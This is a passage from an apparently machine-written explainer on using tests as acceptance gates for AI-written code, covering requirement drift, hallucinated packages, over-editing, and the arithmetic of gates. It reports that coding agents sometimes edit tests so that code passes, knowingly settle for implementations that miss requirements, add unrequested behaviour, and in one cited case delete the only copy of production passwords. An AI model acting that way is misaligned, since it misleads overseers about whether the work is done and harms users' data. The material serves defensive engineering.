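# Tests as acceptance checks on AI-written code: catching requirement drift and hallucinated functionality

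## Specifications, tests and AI-written code

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. A specification states what the program should do, either in ordinary prose or in a form that a computer can check. Since about 2021, language models, which learn from large bodies of text and code, have written a growing share of programs from descriptions in plain English. Their code usually runs and looks right, but it may not do what the user asked for. One way to find out is to turn the request into tests and accept the code only if it passes them.

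### A request with two readings

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the name "intent gap" to the distance between what a user means and what a program does, and illustrates it with a very small request: remove duplicates from a list. Take the list [1,2,3,2,4]. One reader keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. Another throws out every number that occurs more than once and returns [1,3,4]. Either reading fits on one line of Python:

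```python
def keep_one_copy(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def drop_repeated(numbers):
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

According to Lahiri, a typical model produces the first. That suits someone who wants each address on a mailing list once, but someone who wants the customers who ordered exactly once gets the wrong names without an error message. The Lisp function *remove-duplicates* follows a third reading, deleting the earlier copies and keeping the last, which gives (1 3 2 4). A human programmer would choose between the readings by asking or from knowledge of the business, whereas a model, Lahiri argues, chooses by statistical patterns in its training data.

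A test can settle it too:

```python
def test_remove_duplicates():
    numbers = [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]
    result = remove_duplicates(numbers)
    assert result == [1, 3, 4]
```

The list on the second line is the input. The third line is the call, which runs the program under test. The last line is the assertion, a condition that must hold or the test fails, and the list [1,3,4] inside it is the expected result. The test fails if `remove_duplicates` has the body of `keep_one_copy` and passes if it has the body of `drop_repeated`. Changing the expected result to [1,2,3,4], to match the first reading, reverses these outcomes.

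The input needs as much care as the expected result. Programs following any of the three readings return [1,2,3] unchanged, so a test with that input would pass them all. The list [1,2,2,3] exposes the program that drops repeated numbers entirely, but it does not distinguish keeping the first copy from keeping the last, because both leave [1,2,3]. For larger programs, the input may not be enough to define a test. *SWEBOK v4* (2024), the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, points out that a system can react differently to the same input depending on its state, as a cash machine does when the account is empty. A full test case therefore also specifies the starting conditions. Programmers call a set of test cases a test suite.

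### What a test can establish

The test above expects [1,3,4] because somebody decided that was right, but it doesn't include the reason. The source of such a decision is called the test oracle. It can be a person, a written rule, a trusted second program (a reference implementation), or a model's guess. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and allows it to give an answer for some inputs and none for others (a partial oracle). The easiest oracle to use is a crash, because nobody needs to know the right answer to see that a crash is wrong. It doesn't help with the duplicates, because every version runs without crashing.

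Test inputs are much easier to produce than oracles, which determine the expected results. A computer can generate a million lists of integers in seconds, but each one needs an expected result, and in most industrial testing, according to Barr and colleagues, a person has to check the behaviour by hand. For the same reason, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 87 research records, separates who proposes a test's input from who determines its expected output. A model may propose the input while a reference implementation determines the output, so calling the result simply a "generated test" leaves out the important detail of where the expected output came from.

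Even with a perfect oracle, tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A function that ignores its input and always returns [1,3,4] passes the test above. A second test would expose it, but no practical number of tests rules out every wrong program. A list of five 32-bit integers can take 2<sup>160</sup> different values, about 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup>, and a machine that ran a billion tests a second would need more than 10<sup>31</sup> years to try them all. In August 1969, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that tests can reveal bugs but cannot prove that a program has none, and that a demonstration of correctness should rest on the text of the program instead. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes exceptions where the possible inputs are few enough to try them all. A function of two true-or-false values, for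 example, has only four possible inputs, so four tests cover every case.

Between the single example and the proof lies the property, a condition that must hold for every input. Lahiri states the second reading of the duplicates request as a property of the output, or postcondition. Written out as loops, it comes to this:

```python
for x in result:
    assert numbers.count(x) == 1
for x in numbers:
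    if numbers.count(x) == 1:
        assert x in result
```

The first loop checks that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. The second checks that the result includes every such number. Neither mentions [1,3,4], so a computer can apply them to any list, including lists nobody thought of. Running them on a thousand random lists is still testing, though. A program can also run these checks every time it executes, but this catches a violation only when it happens. Only a proof covers all possible inputs, and it requires a fuller specification and more complex tools.

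A property can be less strict than an example. The property's two loops accept the results [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4], while the example's one-line assertion rejects both. In Lahiri's terms, a specification is unsound if it rejects correct programs and incomplete if it accepts incorrect ones.

Testers also sort tests by purpose. A unit test checks one separately testable piece, such as the function `remove_duplicates`, in isolation, and the person who wrote the piece usually writes the test. An acceptance test checks whether the whole system satisfies the requirements and its users' expectations. For a mailing program, it might load a customer file, send a newsletter and check who received it. The whole system can't be correct unless its units are. If a program has N components, each correct with probability p, Dijkstra put the chance that the whole works at no more than p<sup>N</sup>, so a hundred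 components at 99% each give at most 37%. Even when every unit works as its programmer intended, the product can still be wrong. For example, `remove_duplicates` might keep one copy of each customer when the newsletter was meant only for one-time buyers.

A regression test is a test of either sort that programmers run again after a change, to check that what worked before still works. Suppose someone rewrites `drop_repeated` to run faster, since the version above recounts the whole list for each element. They can run the old test unaltered to check that the new code still behaves as before.

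### Writing the test first

In test-driven development (TDD), programmers write each test before the code it checks. The programmer Kent Beck, whose book on the method appeared in 2002, restated it in *Canon TDD* in December 2023 because critics kept attacking something else. In his description, the programmer first lists the cases that the new behaviour should cover, then turns exactly one of them into a runnable test. The test fails at first, and the programmer changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass. The programmer can then refactor, which means improving how the code is built without changing its behaviour. These steps are repeated for each case until the list is empty. The cycle is usually called Red–Green–Refactor, after the colours that testing tools use to show failure and success.

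For the duplicates, the test cases might include an empty list, a list without repeats, [1,2,3,2,4], and [5,5,5]. On the second reading, the answer for [5,5,5] is an empty list. Writing that case down forces somebody to decide, before any code exists, whether that is what they want.

The first failure shows that a test is able to fail. One that has never failed may, for instance, contain no assertion, which Beck lists among the common mistakes. The test also has to fail for the right reason. Liang and colleagues distinguish a test that exposes the missing behaviour from one that merely does not compile or runs in a broken environment. Another of Beck's mistakes applies directly to machine-written tests: running the program, copying what it computed and pasting that in as the expected result, which he says "defeats double checking". A test written this way for `keep_one_copy` will expect [1,2,3,4]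 and pass, whether or not that output is correct.

Beck also considers it a mistake to turn the whole list into tests at the start, because making the first test pass may change the programmer's mind about the rest. Experiments with language models often do this by giving the model a finished test suite. Liang and colleagues therefore reserve the name TDD for the full cycle and classify tests in a prompt, or failures reported back to a model, as separate mechanisms. Any gain from showing a model some tests may come only from the extra information in the request and not from the order of work.

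Behaviour-driven development grew out of TDD when Dan North, who was teaching the method, found that programmers did not know where to start, what to test or what to call their tests. North's account, published in *Better Software* magazine in March 2006, replaces the vocabulary of tests with one of behaviour. With the business analyst Chris Matts, North devised a template for acceptance criteria that customers and programmers can both read. The duplicates request would look like this:

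```gherkin
Given a list containing 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4
When the user removes duplicates
Then the list contains only 1, 3 and 4
```

The Given line describes the state of the world beforehand, the When line the event, and the Then line the expected outcome. A programmer links each line to a piece of code so that the scenario runs as a test. Fowler (2013), in *Given When Then*, notes that programmers had arrived at much the same division under other names, including Arrange, Act, Assert. North's example is a cash machine. In two of its scenarios, a customer asks for cash, but the state of the account differs. The machine dispenses the money if the account is in credit and refuses if it is overdrawn past the limit, and it returns the card in both cases.

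North also gives three reasons a test may fail later on. The programmer may have introduced a bug and should fix it. The behaviour may have moved to another part of the program, and the test should move with it. Or the requirement may have changed, in which case the programmer should delete the test, which novices, in North's experience, are afraid to do.

### Coding agents and their scores

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent runs the model in a loop. The model writes an edit or a command, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the output to the model's input, and the model continues from there. This lets agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's coding agent read files, change them, run the tests and try again, often without a person reviewing the steps.

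Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Test-Driven Development for Code Generation*, built a simple loop that uses tests to correct generated code. The model receives a problem statement and some tests and writes a function. PyTest, a standard Python testing tool, runs the tests and collects the crashes and failures. A second prompt asks the model to explain, without writing code, what went wrong and what to fix, and explicitly forbids changing the tests. This advice goes into the first prompt for another attempt. The loop stops when the tests pass, after five rounds, or when the same tests have failed three times, because the advice usually began to repeat by the third or fourth round.

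To compare models, researchers run them on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with tests attached. The commonest score is pass@1, the proportion of problems that a model solves with a single attempt, where "solves" means that the code passes all the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate the general form, pass@k, by drawing n programs for each problem, counting the c that pass, and averaging this quantity over the problems:

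$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n are all failures. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If 2 programs out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. To benefit from the extra samples, however, a user needs tests that pick out a correct program from the hundred.

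Those problems make up HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises, each with a function heading, a short description and on average 7.7 tests. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, screened by human reviewers. Solving each issue requires changing an existing code base so that the project's tests pass.

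These benchmarks also differ in whether the model can see the tests. MBPP's tests are normally part of the prompt, as *Dr. Boot* (2025) points out. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests that decide the score stay hidden until the model has finished. Mathews and Nagappan gave the model the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then judged the result with a hidden set up to 80 times as large. A program written to fit only the visible tests has a fair chance of failing the hidden ones.

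## Silent functional errors, requirement drift and hallucinated functionality

Code makes a silent functional error when it runs without visible failure but does something other than what the specification requires. If A(x) is the set of results that the specification allows for an input x, then a program P makes a silent functional error on x when it finishes normally and P(x) is not in A(x). On the second reading of the duplicates request, A([1,2,3,2,4]) contains only [1,3,4] if the specification fixes the order, and all six orderings of 1, 3 and 4 if it doesn't.

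A crash is not silent, since any run that reaches the fault stops with an error message. A style fault, such as a badly named variable or a line with no effect, leaves P(x) unchanged. A requirement that was wrong from the start is a different problem. If a shop asks for its one-time buyers but needs everyone who bought something this year, the program can satisfy the specification and still send the newsletter to the wrong people. It will also pass a test derived from the request, because the expected result contains the same mistake.

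Requirement drift occurs when code moves further from its stated requirements over successive generations or edits. Suppose the shop first asks for a list with each customer once, in order of first purchase. It then asks the model to ignore capitalization when comparing names, and the model rewrites the function with a Python set, which does not keep the order. When the shop asks for a faster import, the model removes a check for missing addresses that the shop had also required. Each edit satisfies the latest request and nothing crashes, but the program now violates two earlier requirements. Only requirements still in force count, so losing the order is not drift if the shop has decided that it no longer matters.

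Hallucinated functionality is behaviour, an interface or a feature in generated code that the requirement does not support, or that does not exist. It can overlap with silent functional errors and requirement drift. For example, an invented rule that changes a required result is also a silent functional error. The term applies when the code does something that the request gives no reason for. It does not cover the choices every program has to make where the requirement leaves details open, such as the wording of an error message.

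### Why AI widens the intent gap

Lahiri's intent gap includes all of these errors, as well as cases where the requirement itself is wrong. Tests derived from the written request measure how far the code departs from it, so they cannot measure the part of the gap between the request and what the user wanted.

The gap is as old as programming, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it for two reasons. First, models produce code faster than people can review it, so people carefully examine a shrinking share of it. In "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's term for describing a program in plain language and accepting the result with little or no review, people may not read the code at all. Second, generated code compiles, looks right and often passes a few tests even when it is wrong, which in Lahiri's view makes its errors harder to spot than those in handwritten code.

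Lahiri argues these points without measuring them, but an experiment with 72 people offers some support for the second. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave each participant one of two small Python tasks to solve with ChatGPT-4o, such as suggesting free times for a meeting. A third of them prompted the model however they liked. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs and Given–When–Then criteria. The rest also had to write down what must always hold, what the program must not do, the edge cases and the rules for breaking ties. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Participants who had not spelled out these additional requirements overestimated the correctness of their code by about 23 percentage points.

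The short template reduced failures by only 8.7%, while the long one reduced them by 47.2%. Failures from unsupported assumptions fell by 59.5%. Onagh and Nayebi call the cause "assumption injection", meaning that the model fills gaps in an incomplete specification instead of generating a clarifying question. The hidden tests partly checked plausible rules that the task description never stated, and the long template prompted people to consider rules of that kind. The experiment is therefore better evidence for settling open questions before generation than for any particular format. It also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A single change caused drift in some programs. When Onagh and Nayebi added the requirement that no Friday meeting may start after 15:00, these programs failed tests they had passed before.

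A model can also read a requirement correctly and still fail to meet it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that consider an implementation that meets a requirement, then choose one that does not, for a reason they find acceptable.

### Silent errors in translated code

Silent errors are easier to count when converting code from one language version to another, because the old program shows what the new one should do. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked eleven models to convert 60 short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Twenty were semantic traps, in which the same text means something different in the two versions; twenty were syntactic traps, such as calls to functions that Python 3 has moved or removed; and twenty were benign controls that need no change, such as adding two numbers. Each model received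 every function with three wordings of the instruction, for 660 calls per group and 1,980 in all.

Division is the typical semantic trap:

```python
def midpoint(low, high):
    return (low + high) / 2
```

For 2 and 5, this function returns 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3, so a correct conversion has to replace `/` with `//`, which rounds down. The models changed the behaviour in 39.7% of the calls with semantic traps, 12.7% of those with syntactic traps and 7.0% of those with benign controls. For traps involving numbers, the rate was 57%. The controls measure how often models break code they should have left alone. Two of the eleven models produced 40 of the 46 failures on the controls, and six produced none.

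Reddy and colleagues call every such change "drift", although it happens in a single step. In the terms used above, each change is a silent functional error, and drift is the accumulation of such errors. They required each result to match in type as well as value. Python treats 2 and 2.0 as equal, and under that looser comparison the 39.7% falls to about 26.7%. The stricter comparison is safer because code that uses the result as a list index works with 2 but crashes with 2.0. Still, a user should not expect 39.7% of code to be wrong today, because the functions were designed as traps, none was longer than ten lines, and the newest model tested was GPT-5.1.

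Reddy and colleagues then showed each model the old function and its own conversion, without saying who had written it, and asked whether the behaviour was the same. The models approved 83 of their 262 semantic errors, or 31.7%. One model approved all 25 of its own errors. In one explanation, it correctly noted that Python 2 and Python 3 divide integers differently, then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because the new code used the same operator. Six models approved none of their errors, but a reviewer that rejected everything would also approve none. Running both versions of `midpoint` on 2 and 5 exposes the error without relying on a model's judgement.

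### Classifications of code hallucination

*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) points out that no classification of code hallucinations is universally accepted. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 papers and defined a code hallucination as output that looks correct but relies on fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements. They distinguished errors of factuality (calling a linear regression function that NumPy lacks), faithfulness (writing a bubble sort when asked for a merge sort) and compatibility (using a feature missing from the installed version of a library).

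*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition of hallucination, which requires an explicit conflict with the request, the surrounding code or established knowledge and excludes errors of reasoning. For example, if the task defines a number sequence as starting 1, 3, a program that starts it 1, 1 contains a hallucination, while one that starts it correctly but uses an element it has not yet computed contains an ordinary error. Of the 1,212 hallucinations found in 3,120 programs, 39.6% conflicted with the requirement, 34.9% with established knowledge and 25.5% with other parts of the code. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (2024) found a similar share, 43.53%, for conflicts with task requirements. Both figures are dated, since they describe models such as an early 2024 version of GPT-4.

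*Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) defines hallucination much more broadly, to include any code that runs but does not meet the functional requirements. It also includes unfinished code, which Liu and colleagues leave out. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

Gao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues sort errors mainly by what the code conflicts with. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* sorts them partly by when the failure shows: when the code is compiled, while it runs, or only in a wrong result. For someone who has to accept or reject the code, it also matters whether a derived test would expose the error:

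| Hallucinated functionality | Does running the code expose it? | Does a derived test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A package or interface that does not exist | Usually, when the program reaches it | Yes, if the test reaches it |
| Invented behaviour inside a requested feature | Rarely | Yes, if the input triggers it and the requirement fixes the result |
| A requested feature that is only a stub | Often not | Yes, if the test checks what the feature does |
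| A feature nobody asked for | No | No, unless it disturbs something requested |

### Packages that do not exist

A package is a bundle of code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model makes up a package name, the installation normally fails. If it makes up a function in a real package, Python raises an error only when it runs the call, so a mistake in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed until a test or a customer triggers it.

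The latest rates of invented packages come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Churilov gave about 40,000 prompts to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. In the 2024 study that Churilov was repeating, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models 21.7%. Those older figures are out of date, and DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in the new group, had a rate of 4.8%. The five models answered without looking anything up, whereas a coding agent with access to the registry can check whether a package exists.

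Such counts are easy to inflate. Python programmers install scikit-learn but import it as `sklearn`, and Churilov's earlier versions counted correct imports like this as inventions. Correcting this and other measurement errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The much higher figure in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* may also be inflated. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) classed 22.23% of references to Rust packages as hallucinated, but they report that nearly half of these were names of real modules that the code referred to wrongly. Their list of the most common inventions also includes "trefcell" and "thashset", which look like the standard names RefCell and HashSet with a tab character misread as a "t". An invalid reference in Rust typically stops the program from building, so nobody needs a special test to find it.

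An invented package name can still install if somebody has registered it. In "slopsquatting", an attacker publishes a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names hallucinated by small local models already exist on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough, and neither is a functional test, because a malicious package can also do what the program needs. A list of approved packages is a better safeguard.

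### Invented behaviour and stubs

Invented behaviour inside a requested feature is harder to notice. This version of the duplicates function also sorts:

```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return sorted(x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
```

Suppose a function should remove every value that occurs more than once, but it also sorts the remaining values. It passes a test with [1,2,3,2,4] because the expected result, [1,3,4], is already in order. If the requirement says to keep the original order, a test with [4,2,3,2,1] exposes the error, because the function returns [1,3,4] instead of [4,3,1]. If the requirement doesn't mention order, no test derived from it can show that the sorted result is wrong.

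*RobuNFR* (2025) describes an experiment in which models had to make code more reliable as well as correct. One model added a check that the three sides it received could form a triangle. This conflicted with the result the task specified, and the program failed, even though the check seems sensible. Such extra validation often takes effect only on unusual inputs, so a derived test needs one of those inputs to find it.

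A stub is a feature that has a name but little or no working code. In *RealBench*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) had six models generate whole Python projects from written requirements and design diagrams. One model wrote a navigation class whose methods to calculate a direction, move, and check for arrival each contained only `pass`, the Python statement that does nothing. Calling such a method returns an empty value without an error. Another generated program was supposed to audit the text and metadata in a database. It could create and delete collections of data but had no auditing code.

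A test derived from the requirements easily catches a stub as long as the test checks the code's effect. If a stubbed `send_newsletter` returns `True`, a test that checks only the return value will pass, but one that checks for the message in a test mailbox will fail. Someone must also have written a test for that part of the requirements.

### Features nobody asked for

Suppose a program passes every test derived from its requirement, and the model then adds an unrequested command that exports all customer addresses to a file. The existing tests never call this command, so they still pass as long as it does not change the requested behaviour. More tests of the same kind do not help, because each one checks that something requested is present. The extra command needs maintenance and may leak the addresses, which is one of many ways a program can pass its tests and still have a security flaw.

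*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gives an example of a bug whose known minimal repair changes one line. GPT-5.4 added 60 lines that validate inputs, convert data types, hide missing values and resample the data. Both versions pass all five of the task's tests.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examines how common such additions are in 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. The researchers undid each block of changes separately and reran the benchmark's tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the human developers' patches for the same issues. Of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed with further inputs, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an exception.

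A block that no test depends on may still serve the request, because the tests may not cover all of it. Goel and colleagues therefore tried a second criterion, which also counts a block as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. The agents' code was 2.3 percentage points better than the developers' when judged by the tests alone, but 4.5 points worse by the second criterion, which favours the developers because it uses their patch as the standard. Agents clearly add behaviour that no test requires, but whether they do so more than people depends on the measure.

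Sometimes an unrequested addition breaks a test. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an issue in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, that asked for one new argument when writing tables. A model working alone solved it in 24 lines. In a second setup, other models reviewed the plan, and the review included a question about what would happen if the user called `read()` separately. The resulting 32-line patch added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting, neither of which the issue required, and it failed the hidden tests. Tests can catch an unrequested change that affects behaviour they already cover, but an addition that doesn't affect that behaviour needs a different kind of check.

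**Tests of prohibitions.** A requirement can say what a program must not do, and a test can check it. This one fails if the function alters the list it receives:

```python
def test_leaves_input_unchanged():
    numbers = [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]
    remove_duplicates(numbers)
    assert numbers == [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]
```

Nobody can think of a prohibition for every feature that a model might add. A broader test records the files, database entries and outgoing messages before and after a run, and fails if anything changes that the request did not mention. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used checks of this kind on agents' actions. In one scenario, an agent asked to tidy a folder deleted the rubbish, as requested, but also deleted the only copy of the production passwords. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have passed. When Qu and colleagues removed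 the statement of limits from the request, the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

**Checks on the public interface.** The requirement for a mailing program may name two functions for others to use. A test can compare that list with what the module really offers:

```python
import inspect
import mailing

def test_public_functions():
    found = {name for name, f in inspect.getmembers(mailing, inspect.isfunction)
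             if f.__module__ == "mailing" and not name.startswith("_")}
    assert found == {"remove_duplicates", "send_newsletter"}
```

An extra `export_customers` function makes this test fail. The same check works for commands, web addresses and a function's parameters. It cannot find additions inside a permitted function, such as a `send_newsletter` that also keeps a copy of every message. It can also reject good code. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the design called for a function named `directory_to_markdown`, but the model omitted it and wrote three unspecified functions, two of which build a document's structure and write it to a file. Li and colleagues call the three needless, but they may do the same job, divided differently. The check works best when the requirement fixes the public names and leaves the programmer free to add private helpers, which the test above ignores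 because their names start with an underscore.

Coverage tools record which lines run during a test, so they can reveal code that no requirement's test reaches. When only the tests derived from the requirements are run, any line that never runs belongs either to an unrequested feature or to a requirement that nobody has tested. This run has to exclude tests written by the agent, since an agent may write tests for its own additions. In Goel and colleagues' data, 81.5% of the agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified changed a test file.

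Coverage misses additions that run every time, like the line that keeps a copy of each newsletter. Undoing each change and rerunning the tests, as Goel and colleagues did, finds those too, but deleting code automatically based on the results isn't safe. When they removed every block that the tests visible to the agent still passed without, they eliminated 67% of the unneeded code. But more than half of what they removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. Asking the agent to audit its own changes was more precise, since 66% of the blocks it marked were unneeded, but it found only 36% of the unneeded code.

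*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether the specification describes each outside call and error condition in the generated code. If it doesn't, the code may have unwanted behaviour or the specification may be incomplete. Tests cannot distinguish the two, so someone who knows what the program is for has to decide whether to delete the behaviour or add it to the specification with its own test.

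## Tests as an acceptance gate, and how far a gate can cut errors

A requirement's tests can be used at several points when a model generates code. For example, one test gives `remove_duplicates` the list [1,2,3,2,4] and expects [1,3,4]. A programmer can put this test in the prompt to show which reading of the requirement is intended. If the program fails the test, the surrounding software can return the failure message to the model and ask for a repair. If the model has written twenty programs, the test can help to choose among them. The test is an acceptance gate only when it is used to decide whether the finished program goes into the product.

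Liang and colleagues call the other three test-conditioned generation, execution-guided refinement and test-based selection, though their selection category also covers rejecting candidates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes more sharply between ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, and verification, which accepts or rejects each one separately. The difference matters most when every candidate is wrong. Given twenty wrong programs, a ranking method such as CodeT, which looks for agreement between generated programs and generated tests, still picks one, while a gate can reject them all.

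A model that is shown a test does not always follow it either. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qwen3.6-27B always implemented a rule correctly when the prompt stated it in words. When only the expected results in the tests were changed to match a different rule, the model switched to that rule in 60.6% of cases. The experiment covered only 20 families of tasks, so the true figure could lie anywhere from about 43% to 77%.

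One suite can serve all four purposes, but then its final result is less informative. A repair loop stops when the tests pass, so a gate that reruns the same tests won't reject any code that has already passed them. A useful gate needs tests that the model had no access to while working on the code.

### Who may change the tests

A gate's effectiveness also depends on who can edit its tests. Among the systems that Liang and colleagues compare, TDFlow, which repairs bugs, locks its tests once it has created them, while TDD-Agent can revise both the tests and the code as it works. Revision is useful when a model notices that its own test expects the wrong answer. But if the code passes after a test has been edited, the edit may have corrected the specification, or it may have weakened what the code has to do. According to Liang and colleagues, telling these apart requires knowing how and why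 the agent edited the test, and checking the original requirement against independent evidence.

Prompting an agent not to edit the tests is weaker than making the edit impossible. For testing procedures in general, Liang and colleagues distinguish a written instruction from an external check that blocks the action. A gate in the strict sense therefore runs outside the agent's control, on a copy of the tests that the agent cannot edit.

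### What a gate does to the error rate

A gate can make two kinds of mistake. It can let a wrong program through (a false pass) or refuse a correct one (a false rejection). Let p be the share of candidates that are correct before the gate, a the share of wrong candidates that pass, and r the share of correct candidates that fail. Then p(1−r) of all candidates are correct and pass, and (1−p)a are wrong and pass. Dividing the correct passes by all the passes gives the correct share of accepted code:

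$$\text{correct share} = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)a}$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 70% of them correct, and the tests pass 30% of the wrong programs and refuse 5% of the correct ones, so that p = 0.70, a = 0.30 and r = 0.05:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 665 | 90 | 755 |
| Refused | 35 | 210 | 245 |

Of the 755 accepted programs, 665 (88.1%) are correct. The share of wrong programs falls from 30% to 11.9%, a cut of about 60%. This is less than the 70% of wrong programs that the gate stops, because the 90 that get through are a share of a smaller total.

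If the same tests check a weaker model, or the same model on harder tasks, the result is much worse. With p = 0.10, the gate accepts 95 correct programs and 270 wrong ones, so only 26% of the accepted code is correct. The tests have not changed and still stop 70% of the wrong programs. The reason is easier to see when the formula is written as odds, meaning the number of correct programs for each wrong one:

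$$\frac{\text{correct accepted}}{\text{wrong accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{a}$$

The first factor belongs to the model and the second to the tests. In both examples the tests multiply the odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. That turns 7 to 3 into 7.4 to 1, but it only turns 1 to 9 into about 1 to 3. This table gives the correct share of accepted code for other values, with r fixed at 0.05:

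| Correct before the gate | a = 0.30 | a = 0.10 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 76.0% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 70% | 88.1% | 95.7% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 96.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

False passes affect these figures far more than false rejections do. At p = 0.70 and a = 0.30, removing all false rejections raises the share of accepted programs that are correct only from 88.1% to 88.6%. For that share to reach 99%, the tests can pass at most 2.2% of wrong programs if the model is right 70% of the time, and about 0.1% if it is right 10% of the time.

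The odds after the gate also determine when accepting code is worth the risk. If a correct program brings a benefit of 1 and a wrong one does harm C, accepting is worthwhile on average as long as C is below those odds. In the first example, the harm can be up to 7.4 times the benefit. In the second, it can be only about a third of the benefit, which rules out most uses that matter.

A second gate checks only the programs that pass the first. If its hidden tests accept 30% of the remaining wrong programs and reject 5% of the correct ones, the share of accepted programs that are correct rises from 88.1% to 95.9%. But the 30% rate has to hold for wrong programs that already passed the first suite, which are likely to be harder to catch than the average wrong program.

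### Trying again until something passes

The gate in the first example leaves 245 requests without a program. The obvious next step is to ask the model again, as often as necessary. Suppose the attempts at a task are independent and p, a and r stay the same. An attempt passes with probability q = p(1−r) + (1−p)a. The first pass comes on attempt k, with a correct program, if k−1 attempts fail and the next one is correct and passes. Adding up these chances over all k gives

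$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-q)^{k-1}\,p(1-r) = \frac{p(1-r)}{q}$$

which is the formula for a single attempt. The earlier failures reveal nothing about the program that finally passes. Resampling gets more tasks done, but the accepted code is no better. Of 1,000 requests, 881 now end with a correct program instead of 665, and 119 end with a wrong one instead of 90.

The risk of accepting a wrong program is greatest when the model cannot solve the task at all. If every attempt is wrong and the tests pass only 1% of wrong programs, 250 attempts still have a 92% chance of producing at least one program that passes.

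In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), resampling raised the share of issues that one model solved on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real software issues, from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Resampling a cheaper model could also save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. An issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests, so these gains are only as reliable as those tests.

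Stroebl and colleagues studied gates built from unreliable tests. Their gate was the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP. To decide which programs were really correct, they used the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions of the same benchmarks. For most models they drew 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The weaker a model was on its first attempt, the larger the share of wrong programs among those that passed. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

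Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same pattern without that assumption. If the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of each model's wrong ones, 96% of the accepted programs are correct for a model that is right 87% of the time, compared with 37% for one that is right 13% of the time.

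These happen to be the values that Stroebl and colleagues use to model Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They treat 58% of the HumanEval+ tasks as easy, with p = 0.87, and the other 42% as hard, with p = 0.13. The gate has a = 0.25 and r = 0. For 1,000 tasks, that gives:

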